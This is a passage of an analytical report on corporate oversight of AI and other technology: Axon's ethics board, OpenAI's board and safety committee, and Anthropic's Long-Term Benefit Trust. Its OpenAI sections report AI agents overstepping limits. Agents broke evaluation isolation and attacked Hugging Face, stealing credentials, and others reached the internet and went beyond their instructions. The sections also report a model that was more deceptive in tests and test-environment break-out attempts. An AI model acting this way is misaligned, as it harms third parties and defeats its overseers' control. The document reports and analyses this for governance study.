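Axon later asked the board about a drone that could fire a Taser. The company proposed a small trial in which police would use the drone only where it might keep them from having to fire a gun. In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against the trial. Its members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible trial would need and began writing a public report.

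On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced a far larger plan to place Taser drones in schools and other public buildings, with surveillance cameras and AI to help activate them. Friedman said Axon had never asked the board about any use in schools, according to WIRED's *Axon's Taser-Drone Plans Prompt AI Ethics Board Resignations*.

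Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, argued that the only workable response to a mass shooter was another person with a gun, and that society needed something better. Fortune (2022) reports that if its Taser failed, the drone could ram the attacker as a distraction. Smith denied exploiting the shootings and said a finished drone might be years away. He wanted the idea included in the public debate about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022).

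If the drone really was years away, though, Axon had time to consult its board before announcing it. Friedman said he had "begged" Smith to do so, as the board's operating principles required, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). The members also saw no realistic chance that the drones would solve mass shootings. They had warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance, which they expected to do the most harm to communities that police already watch closely.

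Nine members resigned on 6 June, saying they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". Only eight had voted against the trial, so at least one of the nine had not. The breach of the promise to consult may therefore have mattered to them as much as the drone. They wrote that they had stayed when Axon rejected their advice before, but that this time it had rushed ahead while they were urging it to wait.

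### What the resignations achieved

Axon paused the project within days of announcing it. The company said its announcement was meant to start a conversation, according to Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). The board's vote a few weeks earlier had not prevented the announcement. A public walkout by well-known experts was much harder for Axon to ignore, because it showed police forces and city councils that people with inside knowledge no longer trusted the company.

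Besides the resignations, Axon faced protests from many people on social media. The digital rights group EFF (2022) thanked both the protesters and the board. One of EFF's lawyers was among the nine who resigned. EFF sensibly described the plan as thwarted only "for now", since Axon had paused the drone but had not promised never to build one. Axon later bought a military drone maker.

A board member can resign in protest only once. Before June 2022, Friedman and his colleagues could question Axon's plans in private and vote on them. After resigning, they could publish what they knew and talk to reporters, but they no longer saw what the company was planning. The resignations also removed most of the board members who had been willing to oppose Axon. If all nine had stayed, they might have influenced later products, but they had little reason to expect this after Axon broke its promise to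 consult them.

A threat to resign may be more useful than a resignation if the company believes the threat and fears the publicity. Axon either did not expect its board to leave or thought the drone was worth the risk. A company that is under less public scrutiny, or that already regards its board as a nuisance, might even welcome a resignation.

An employee who resigns alone usually has less effect. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Defense Department use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Google to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, argued against the deal inside the company for months and resigned over it in June. As of August, Google had not withdrawn from the deal, according to Nolan.

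### Face recognition returns in Edmonton

Axon replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which, like the old board, can only give advice.

The 2019 decision on face recognition lasted about six years. On 2 December 2025, the Edmonton Police Service in Canada announced a trial of Axon body cameras that can recognise faces, with up to 50 officers taking part (*Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition*, 2025). According to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025), the software would run in the background once an officer began an investigation or enforcement, and would not alert the officer to a match. Ada Derana's *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada* (2025) reported that the software looked for about 7,000 people on a "high risk" watch list.

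Smith said the trial was "early-stage field research" and not a product launch. There is a case for such a trial, since the technology has changed since 2019 and officers are less likely to confront the wrong person in a test without live alerts. But the cameras scanned members of the public, exposing them to some of the risks of a launched product. An oversight body with authority only over launches would have had no authority over the Edmonton trial.

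Friedman told the Associated Press that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert review, according to the Daily Herald. Before he resigned in 2022, he could have raised such concerns with Smith at a board meeting and asked for the test results.

Alberta's privacy commissioner said that the police had failed to get approval for the trial, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. The ethics board's advice had kept face recognition off Axon's cameras only while Axon agreed with it, but the police's legal duties applied regardless of Axon's position.

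## OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee

Axon's ethics board could only advise, but OpenAI has had bodies with stronger formal powers. A joint board with Microsoft was responsible for approving new models before release, OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive, and a committee of directors can now halt a release.

### Releases that bypassed a joint safety board

Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and sells products built on its models. Around the time of GPT-4, the two companies ran a joint Deployment Safety Board to review the most capable models before either company released them. Both companies wanted to sell the models, so the board was not independent of management, but it did let each company review the other's plans.

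In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that the joint board had not approved the test. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that some of the tests had used an early version of the model and that the joint board had not reviewed them beforehand.

OpenAI's directors heard about the test from an employee, according to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025). Hagey also writes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the directors that winter that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. In 2023, by the same account, Altman told a senior colleague that OpenAI's lawyers thought a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the joint board's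 review. The colleague checked with the company's top lawyer, who did not know where Altman had got that idea.

None of these releases is known to have hurt anyone. But the joint board could review only what someone submitted to it, and a product could reach users without its approval. OpenAI's directors had a similar problem, because they depended on Altman to tell them what the joint board had decided.

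### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a commercial company. Microsoft and the other investors could not vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board, and Altman had no shareholder vote either. The directors therefore had a much stronger legal position than directors at Meta, which its founder controls.

Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. On Friday 17 November 2023 Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying, without giving examples, that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board".

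Investors pressed the board to take Altman back. Microsoft offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Even Sutskever signed it. Many of the employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

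The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the previous directors and Altman, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. Altman then rejoined the board.

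Toner said later that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. This is compatible with the review, since directors can lose trust in a chief executive because he misinforms them about safety. But the directors were not trying to stop a particular launch, so the episode does not show what would have happened if they had tried.

The board's dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive shows that a valid legal power can fail when the people a company depends on refuse to accept the result. The dismissal put every employee's job and shares at risk, and the directors gave staff little reason to accept that risk. An order to delay one model for six weeks would threaten far less and would be easier to explain.

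### A committee with the chief executive on it, then without him

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had jointly led research on controlling very advanced AI, had left earlier that month, and Leike had complained publicly that safety had come second to "shiny products". The new committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety practices and make recommendations to the full board. Altman was one of the four directors on it, so he would be judging processes he was responsible for as chief executive.

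Altman left the committee that September. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who had recently joined the board, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. The board set out the committee's authority in a resolution dated 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published.

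### What two attorneys general secured

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which a public benefit corporation would run the business and the nonprofit would focus on charitable work in fields such as health and education. The nonprofit would have kept no special say over safety. Because American states supervise charities, OpenAI needed to avoid objections from the attorneys general of California, where it operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the two officials pushed OpenAI to keep the company under the nonprofit's control, and Delaware's review took more than a year.

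Both agreed in October 2025 not to block the plan, in return for commitments. Clause 11 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) confirms that the committee can require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The committee therefore does not have to show that managers broke OpenAI's rules.

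The committee belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend all the company's board meetings and receives whatever the company's directors see about safety and security. On those subjects, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider what stockholders would earn, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation must normally balance stockholders' earnings with the corporation's mission.

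These commitments have outside backing that the boards at Meta, DeepMind and Axon lacked. A California court can settle disputes over the memorandum, and neither side can end it alone. OpenAI must give the California Attorney General advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. However, the memorandum does not give him the power to halt a model or require OpenAI to tell him when the committee seeks a delay or managers resist one. Senior people from the company must be available to meet his office every quarter, so he could ask about any delays then.

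Critics of the restructuring thought the outcome was far better than the original plan but saw several ways it could fail. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign against the change, points out that the nonprofit's right to appoint and remove the company's directors means little if the same people sit on both boards. At the time, every nonprofit director except Kolter sat on both. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

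The nonprofit also has money at stake. It received a stake of about 26% in the company, worth $130 billion at the time, and a right to more shares if the company's value rose at least tenfold, to roughly $5 trillion, within 15 years. Not For Private Gain worried that this would make the committee favour speed. The rule that members consider only the mission is meant to prevent this, but the mission is broad enough that someone could argue a fast release serves it by funding charitable work.

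### Who decides on a release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, the promise also covers development, because such a model could do serious harm before anyone outside the company uses it.

Before a release, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The Safety and Security Committee can intervene, and under the October 2025 agreements the chief executive cannot overrule it.

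It is less clear whether a launch can go ahead if the committee does nothing. Besides the power to halt in clause 11, the memorandum requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. A launch would have to wait for the four members to decide if this means that each major model needs their consent, but not if it means only that they can object. The contract would settle this, but it is not public.

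Another gap is that the explicit power to halt covers releases but not training runs. The written resolution covers oversight of both the development and the deployment of models, and the approval right may extend to development too.

### Two delays, disclosed in court

In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, published a few days after the agreements, O'Brien (2025) reported that Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. Kolter said its proceedings were confidential. He said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", and that the agreements largely confirmed authority it already had.

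In May 2026 Kolter testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had brought against the company. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a later report from the same campaign, Kolter said the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said it had also delayed models many other times by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that there had been no pushback when it used its authority.

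This is the best public evidence that the committee affects launches. It suggests that the committee reviews at least some models before release, and that a request for data can briefly and informally delay a launch without anyone accusing managers of recklessness. But nobody outside OpenAI knows which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Managers may have agreed with both requests, or even welcomed them. The lack of pushback means that, as far as the public knows, the committee has not yet had to enforce a decision against a chief executive who wanted to go ahead.

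### The attack on Hugging Face

The committee's biggest test began while OpenAI was internally evaluating the hacking skills of AI agents, copies of its unreleased models that carry out tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Not For Private Gain. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. They ran code on its servers, stole credentials and copied private code.

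Several people at OpenAI had chances to stop the attack. Staff noticed agents communicating in May but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. It realised its own models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July.

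OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack, but not whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs in May or June. If nobody did, the committee was in a similar position to the Credit Suisse directors who knew nothing about Archegos. If someone did, its members had at least an argument for intervening, since they also oversee development. But staff who saw the activity first-hand misjudged it, and part-time directors reading a summary might not have judged it more accurately.

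### The pause announced in August

In response to the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. OpenAI announced this pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

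A second finding had added to the pressure. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for hacking. The framework requires safeguards during development for models at that level. OpenAI acknowledged great cost and delay to its research, and estimated that its expanded monitoring would use about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

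The pause was real and expensive, but in its August announcement OpenAI attributes every decision to "we" and does not mention the committee. OpenAI's account therefore does not show whether the committee demanded the pause, approved a plan from managers, or learned of the pause afterwards.

The same announcement does identify who should act in future emergencies. If monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule resembles the stopping boundary of a clinical trial, because OpenAI chose it before seeing the case it will apply to. A committee that has to arrange a meeting could not respond that fast, but it could check that the teams obey the rule and that nobody loosens it when it becomes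 inconvenient.

The monitoring also has limits, because it relies partly on models' written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that this reasoning does not always reflect what a model is doing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told the magazine that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

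### Astra goes ahead

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for hacking, and said the model's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.

The evidence was mixed but mostly favourable. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past Astra, though OpenAI has further safeguards outside the model. Another test, based on the Hugging Face attack, gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of cases and Astra in none, though a model might behave differently outside the test conditions.

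The committee exists to check judgments such as whether one failure in twelve is acceptable for such a powerful model. Unlike a drug trial's monitoring board, which agrees its rules in advance, it had no agreed standard to check this judgment against. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had planned to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, because the existing version did not specify safeguards for that level. The update had not appeared when OpenAI declared Astra ready.

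The Ukrainian report *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) says the committee has the final word on releases such as Astra, which came out in early September. The committee evidently did not stop Astra, but OpenAI's announcement does not record whether the members approved the release, attached conditions or had doubts. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents, and OpenAI did not answer when the news site TechCrunch asked about his view of them.

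### A second pause and a shelved model

On 20 September an agent in another training run, which was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, reached the live internet through a gap in OpenAI's network filters. According to the company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run and "subsequently decided" to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

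The pause became public on 25 September, within hours of OpenAI separately admitting that it was reviewing cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company promised to resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and said it expected to pause again. Training had restarted by 24 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

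On 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to the model it had launched that month. The Wall Street Journal reported that Astra had been more deceptive in tests and had struggled to stay within authorised tasks. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* presents the decision as OpenAI's own. It is the company's clearest case of holding back a finished model for safety, and OpenAI's staff gave the public explanation.

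This could have happened in at least three ways. The Safety Advisory Group may have advised against release and the chief executive agreed, leaving the committee nothing to overrule. The committee may have formally requested a delay. Or managers may have expected the committee to object and withdrawn the model first. The announcement would be the same in all three cases. The third would be a success for the committee, but nobody could count it, just as nobody can count the bad loans that a bank's limit prevents.

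Outside pressure may also explain the decision. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) places it within a wider push in the industry to slow down until safety measures catch up. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown, and OpenAI was about to sign an accord with the White House on AI oversight. A company that holds back a model while politicians and customers are watching closely might not do so when they are paying less attention, which is when an independent committee would matter most.

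The pauses and the shelved release are still good evidence that an AI company will sometimes stop itself, since OpenAI lost time and money on each. But they cannot show that OpenAI would have stopped if its managers had wanted to continue.

### Has OpenAI kept its promises?

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain assessed each of OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general. Its authors are not neutral, since they work for two advocacy groups that had opposed the restructuring, and OpenAI had earlier subpoenaed one of the groups' lawyers. They still rated OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt releases, because of Kolter's testimony.

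They judged it "potentially noncompliant" on three other commitments, including the rule that the company's directors consider only the mission when deciding on safety. The assessment cites the Hugging Face attack, but this is weak evidence by itself, because directors who cared only about safety could still have trusted a test environment that turned out to have holes. Showing a breach would require records of what the directors discussed.

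The criticism about resources is stronger. OpenAI agreed to provide the nonprofit with the staff and services it reasonably needs. No public sign was found that anyone works full-time for the nonprofit on overseeing the company, though it has hired people to give away money. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". DeepMind Health's unpaid reviewers had a secretariat and a budget for outside experts. OpenAI's committee has far greater formal powers, but outsiders cannot tell whether its members depend on the company's employees to interpret the company's test results.

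The third complaint concerns independence. Altman was the only manager among the ten directors then on the nonprofit's board, but six of the ten, including him, had business ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo, for example, runs Quora, whose chatbot platform is a major OpenAI customer. A customer may well want the next model soon, even though it does not necessarily want a dangerous one released and might suffer if one caused a disaster.

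The paper also accuses OpenAI of backing away from its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 the company published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and European rules. It mainly covers models deployed outside the company, but also some internal risks, such as a model evading oversight. It does not commit OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its published framework faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If only the newer document counts as OpenAI's published framework, the company can't be fined under that law for breaking the stronger commitments in its Preparedness Framework.

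OpenAI does not appear to have answered the report point by point, but its actions and other publications address parts of it. The company applied the older framework to Astra and paused work that the newer one might have let it continue. In August it promised to revise the older framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. That would move the check from release to training, where the summer's accidents happened. The paper described full safety cases, like those other dangerous industries use, as an aspiration.

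### Paul Christiano joins the committee

OpenAI filled another gap soon after the critics' assessment. It had promised that within a year at least one nonprofit director besides Kolter would not sit on the company's board. By early September it had added two directors, but each sat on both boards. On 9 September Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. He did not mention a seat on the company's board, so his appointment seems to fulfil Delaware's version of the promise. California's version refers to a "current" director of the nonprofit, and a strict reader could object that Christiano was not one when OpenAI signed.

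Christiano helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback while he worked at OpenAI. He left in 2021 and founded a research centre that studies whether AI models could endanger people. He can probably follow a technical argument about a model's behaviour as well as anyone in the company, so the committee depends less on managers' summaries. Meta's Oversight Board bars former Meta employees, and a similar rule at OpenAI would have excluded him. Such a rule keeps out people who may still be loyal to their old employer, but at an AI company it would also exclude many of the people who understand the technology best.

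In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano gave rough personal estimates of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI, putting it at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced the appointment while under renewed scrutiny over agents that had escaped their restraints, so it had a public-relations reason to choose someone well known for worrying about AI. But the appointment also gave a vote on the committee to someone who had said publicly that developers should slow down where necessary, and whose resignation would be very hard to explain away.

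OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra 19 days after Christiano joined, but it has published nothing linking the two events. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can verify that OpenAI paused its training twice and withheld a model, but not what the committee did, because the committee's proceedings, the resolution that defines its authority and the contract that gives it an approval right are confidential.

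## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's main independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, cannot halt a release, as OpenAI's safety committee can, but it chooses most of the directors who supervise the company's managers. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, so a successful launch does not make them richer. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors with the right incentives at "key junctures", when its decisions could have consequences far beyond the company.

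The trust can therefore influence a launch only through the directors. Trustees who think a model is too dangerous have to persuade the directors to order the managers to stop the launch, or replace the directors with people who will.

### The trustees

Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, Stokel-Walker reports. The trustees now serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026).

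Four of the trust's five seats were filled on 21 October 2026, when Kahn (2026) reported the newest appointment in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Stubbs joined Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve. None of the four made a career in AI safety, although Anthropic lists it first among the trust's fields of expertise. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. People with these backgrounds may well be good at choosing directors, but they would need help to judge whether a worrying test result justifies a delay.

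The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who had become a trustee in January, left to become an Anthropic executive. His move raises the same concern as the paid work that the chair of the Vioxx trial's monitoring board accepted from Merck, though nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee.

### What the prospectus gives to whom

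Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it in November. The offering closed on 20 November, after investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $94 billion in total, according to Anthropic (2026). The terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divide control among several classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
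| T | The trust | Election and removal of four of the seven directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other three directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few specified matters |
| A | Public and other investors | The remaining 49.9% of general votes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Normally no vote |

The founders' 50.1% does not shrink when Anthropic sells more shares, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They must vote it as a group, and if a majority of the remaining founders cannot agree, their votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair, are only two of the seven founders.

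An ordinary shareholder vote cannot remove the trust's four directors. But the trust has a working majority on the seven-seat board only if it fills all four of its seats and its directors agree. In early October, according to loops, one of those seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan), the two Amodeis and one director elected by investors. If they had split three to three over a launch, the chief executive could have broken the tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

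Yoshino and Lemos, the Meta Oversight Board members who criticised Anthropic's arrangements in July, wrote that the trust's appointees held a majority of Anthropic's board. By loops's count, they held only half the occupied seats. The trust could have gained a majority by appointing a fourth director.

### Who can overrule the trustees

Yoshino and Lemos complained that shareholders had "little-understood powers" to override the trust. These powers date from its creation. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's designers, says that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the majority required would rise over time. The designers called this a failsafe. They also wrote that the company and some long-standing stockholders could "enforce" the trust agreement,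 but *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* finds the meaning of this provision puzzling.

Outsiders could not tell from the company's charter how much power stockholders had over the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* concluded that most of this power probably lay in the trust agreement, which was not public. Under the charter in force in October 2026, converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of stock. Loops inferred that any way to dissolve the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement.

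The prospectus makes it clearer who could overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads it as letting the founders do so if the employees join them. Earlier critics had worried mainly about investors. Fortune (2026), for example, reported in June on a paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but warned that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

Founders and employees know the models better than most investors, and many may care more about safety. But it is their launch that the trustees might want to stop, and their shares could lose value. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all the staff took his side. If employees side with the trust, their vote protects it, because the founders would then lack the support they need. On Mowshowitz's reading, the trust would also gain control once enough founders had left.

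### Secrecy and short terms

The prospectus also partly addresses Yoshino and Lemos's complaint that the trust works in "near-total opacity". Investors and the public can now read a description of the trust's powers in a legal filing, and Anthropic can face claims if the filing misleads them. The trustees have also begun to speak publicly, in a two-page commentary at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026).

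A description in a prospectus still cannot replace the agreement itself. Loops noted that the trust also seemed to be party to a voting agreement, which had not been published as of October and might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. If so, the trustees could have less freedom than their power to fill four seats suggests.

Yoshino and Lemos's objection to one-year terms is stronger, since a trustee who must win re-election every year has less security than one with a fixed term of several years. But the other trustees decide on re-election, so the chief executive cannot drop a trustee he dislikes when the year ends. The greater danger is probably that the trustees come to think alike and replace anyone who disagrees.

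Popular AI notes that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, but they can check managers through the directors they choose. In its announcement of Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) calls the trust a check on how the company "develops and deploys AI". That description is accurate, but a reader might think the trustees approve each model.

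### Who decides on a release

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, looked in the prospectus for a duty to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. He told Stokel-Walker, "I don't think I've seen any explicit mandate".

Under its voluntary safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. The policy took effect in July and was still current on 2 December. Anthropic's own experts draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards.

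The one important exception, and the closest the trustees come to a veto, involves what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis. Anthropic might conclude that AI models across the industry pose a high risk, but that its own add little because competitors' models are just as dangerous. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report.

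It has two weaknesses as a way to stop a launch. First, the policy does not specify who decides whether the argument played a "major role", and the managers who would need the trustees' approval also sign off the report. Second, the report follows its own timetable and covers models that are already public. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a much more capable model, but the policy does not require the trust to approve it, so a model could reach customers before the trustees vote.

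The trustees gained better access to information in April 2026. They can now ask for an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their criticisms, apart from confidential details. The company must brief the trustees regularly on training, tests and safeguards. A trust without an AI safety specialist could use these powers to get an expert second opinion, but reviewers have 30 days to comment and a launch may come sooner.

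### What changed in February 2026

The first version of the policy, from 2023, had a clearer rule. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The revision of 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

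This is the familiar objection to pausing alone, and it has some merit. But the old rule also gave directors and trustees a standard to hold managers to, much as a stopping boundary does for a drug trial's monitoring board. Under the new policy, a director who wants a delay has to win an argument about whether the benefits justify the risks, often against people who know the model better.

Anthropic retained some promises to delay, which depend on the state of the competition. They apply to a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. A model can cross it by helping to double the pace of progress. If Anthropic has such a model and no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If competitors with such models all have strong safeguards, Anthropic will match those safeguards or wait.

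Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to launch would be greatest. Anthropic would also be most likely to use the marginal risk argument then, and would need the trustees' approval to do so. This approval power, the trust's strongest over releases, may therefore matter most when the company's own promises do not apply.

That situation may not be far off. On 10 November Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

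The board must approve any further change to the policy and consult the trust first. If the trust's four directors vote together, they can stop managers from loosening the policy again.

### Choosing directors and stopping a launch

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company whose model is due out on 1 June, has a trust like Anthropic's instead of its committee. On 25 May the trustees learn about the failed hacking test at a briefing. They urge the four directors they appointed to postpone the launch. Three agree, but the fourth thinks the chief executive's new filter is good enough and votes with the three directors the trustees did not appoint, so the launch goes ahead by four votes to three.

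To reverse the decision, the trustees would have to remove the fourth director, find a replacement and hold another board meeting, all within days. The new director would have to understand the test results and vote against a chief executive they had just met. Larkfield's original committee of three could have delayed the launch with two votes.

The power to appoint directors is better suited to problems that develop slowly. If Larkfield's chief executive kept releasing models before the testers had finished, the trustees could choose directors who would set stricter rules or hire a new chief executive. A committee that can only halt releases would have to step in again for each model. Directors can also change training, staffing and spending long before a release.

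Replacing directors over a single model would be drastic, and everyone at the company would know it. Trustees might hesitate to start a public fight over a six-week delay. They might have more influence, as at OpenAI, if managers expected an objection and held back doubtful models.

### Has the trust or the board delayed a model?

Neither the trust nor Anthropic's board is known to have delayed or stopped a model launch. The company has held models back, but public accounts attribute this to its chief executive or the US government.

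In June 2026, Anthropic temporarily withdrew its Mythos and Fable models during a dispute with the Trump administration over the models' cybersecurity, according to 杨's Chinese report on Bernanke's appointment, *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构*. A government can put pressure on a company in ways that trustees cannot, though its reasons may be political as well as safety-related.

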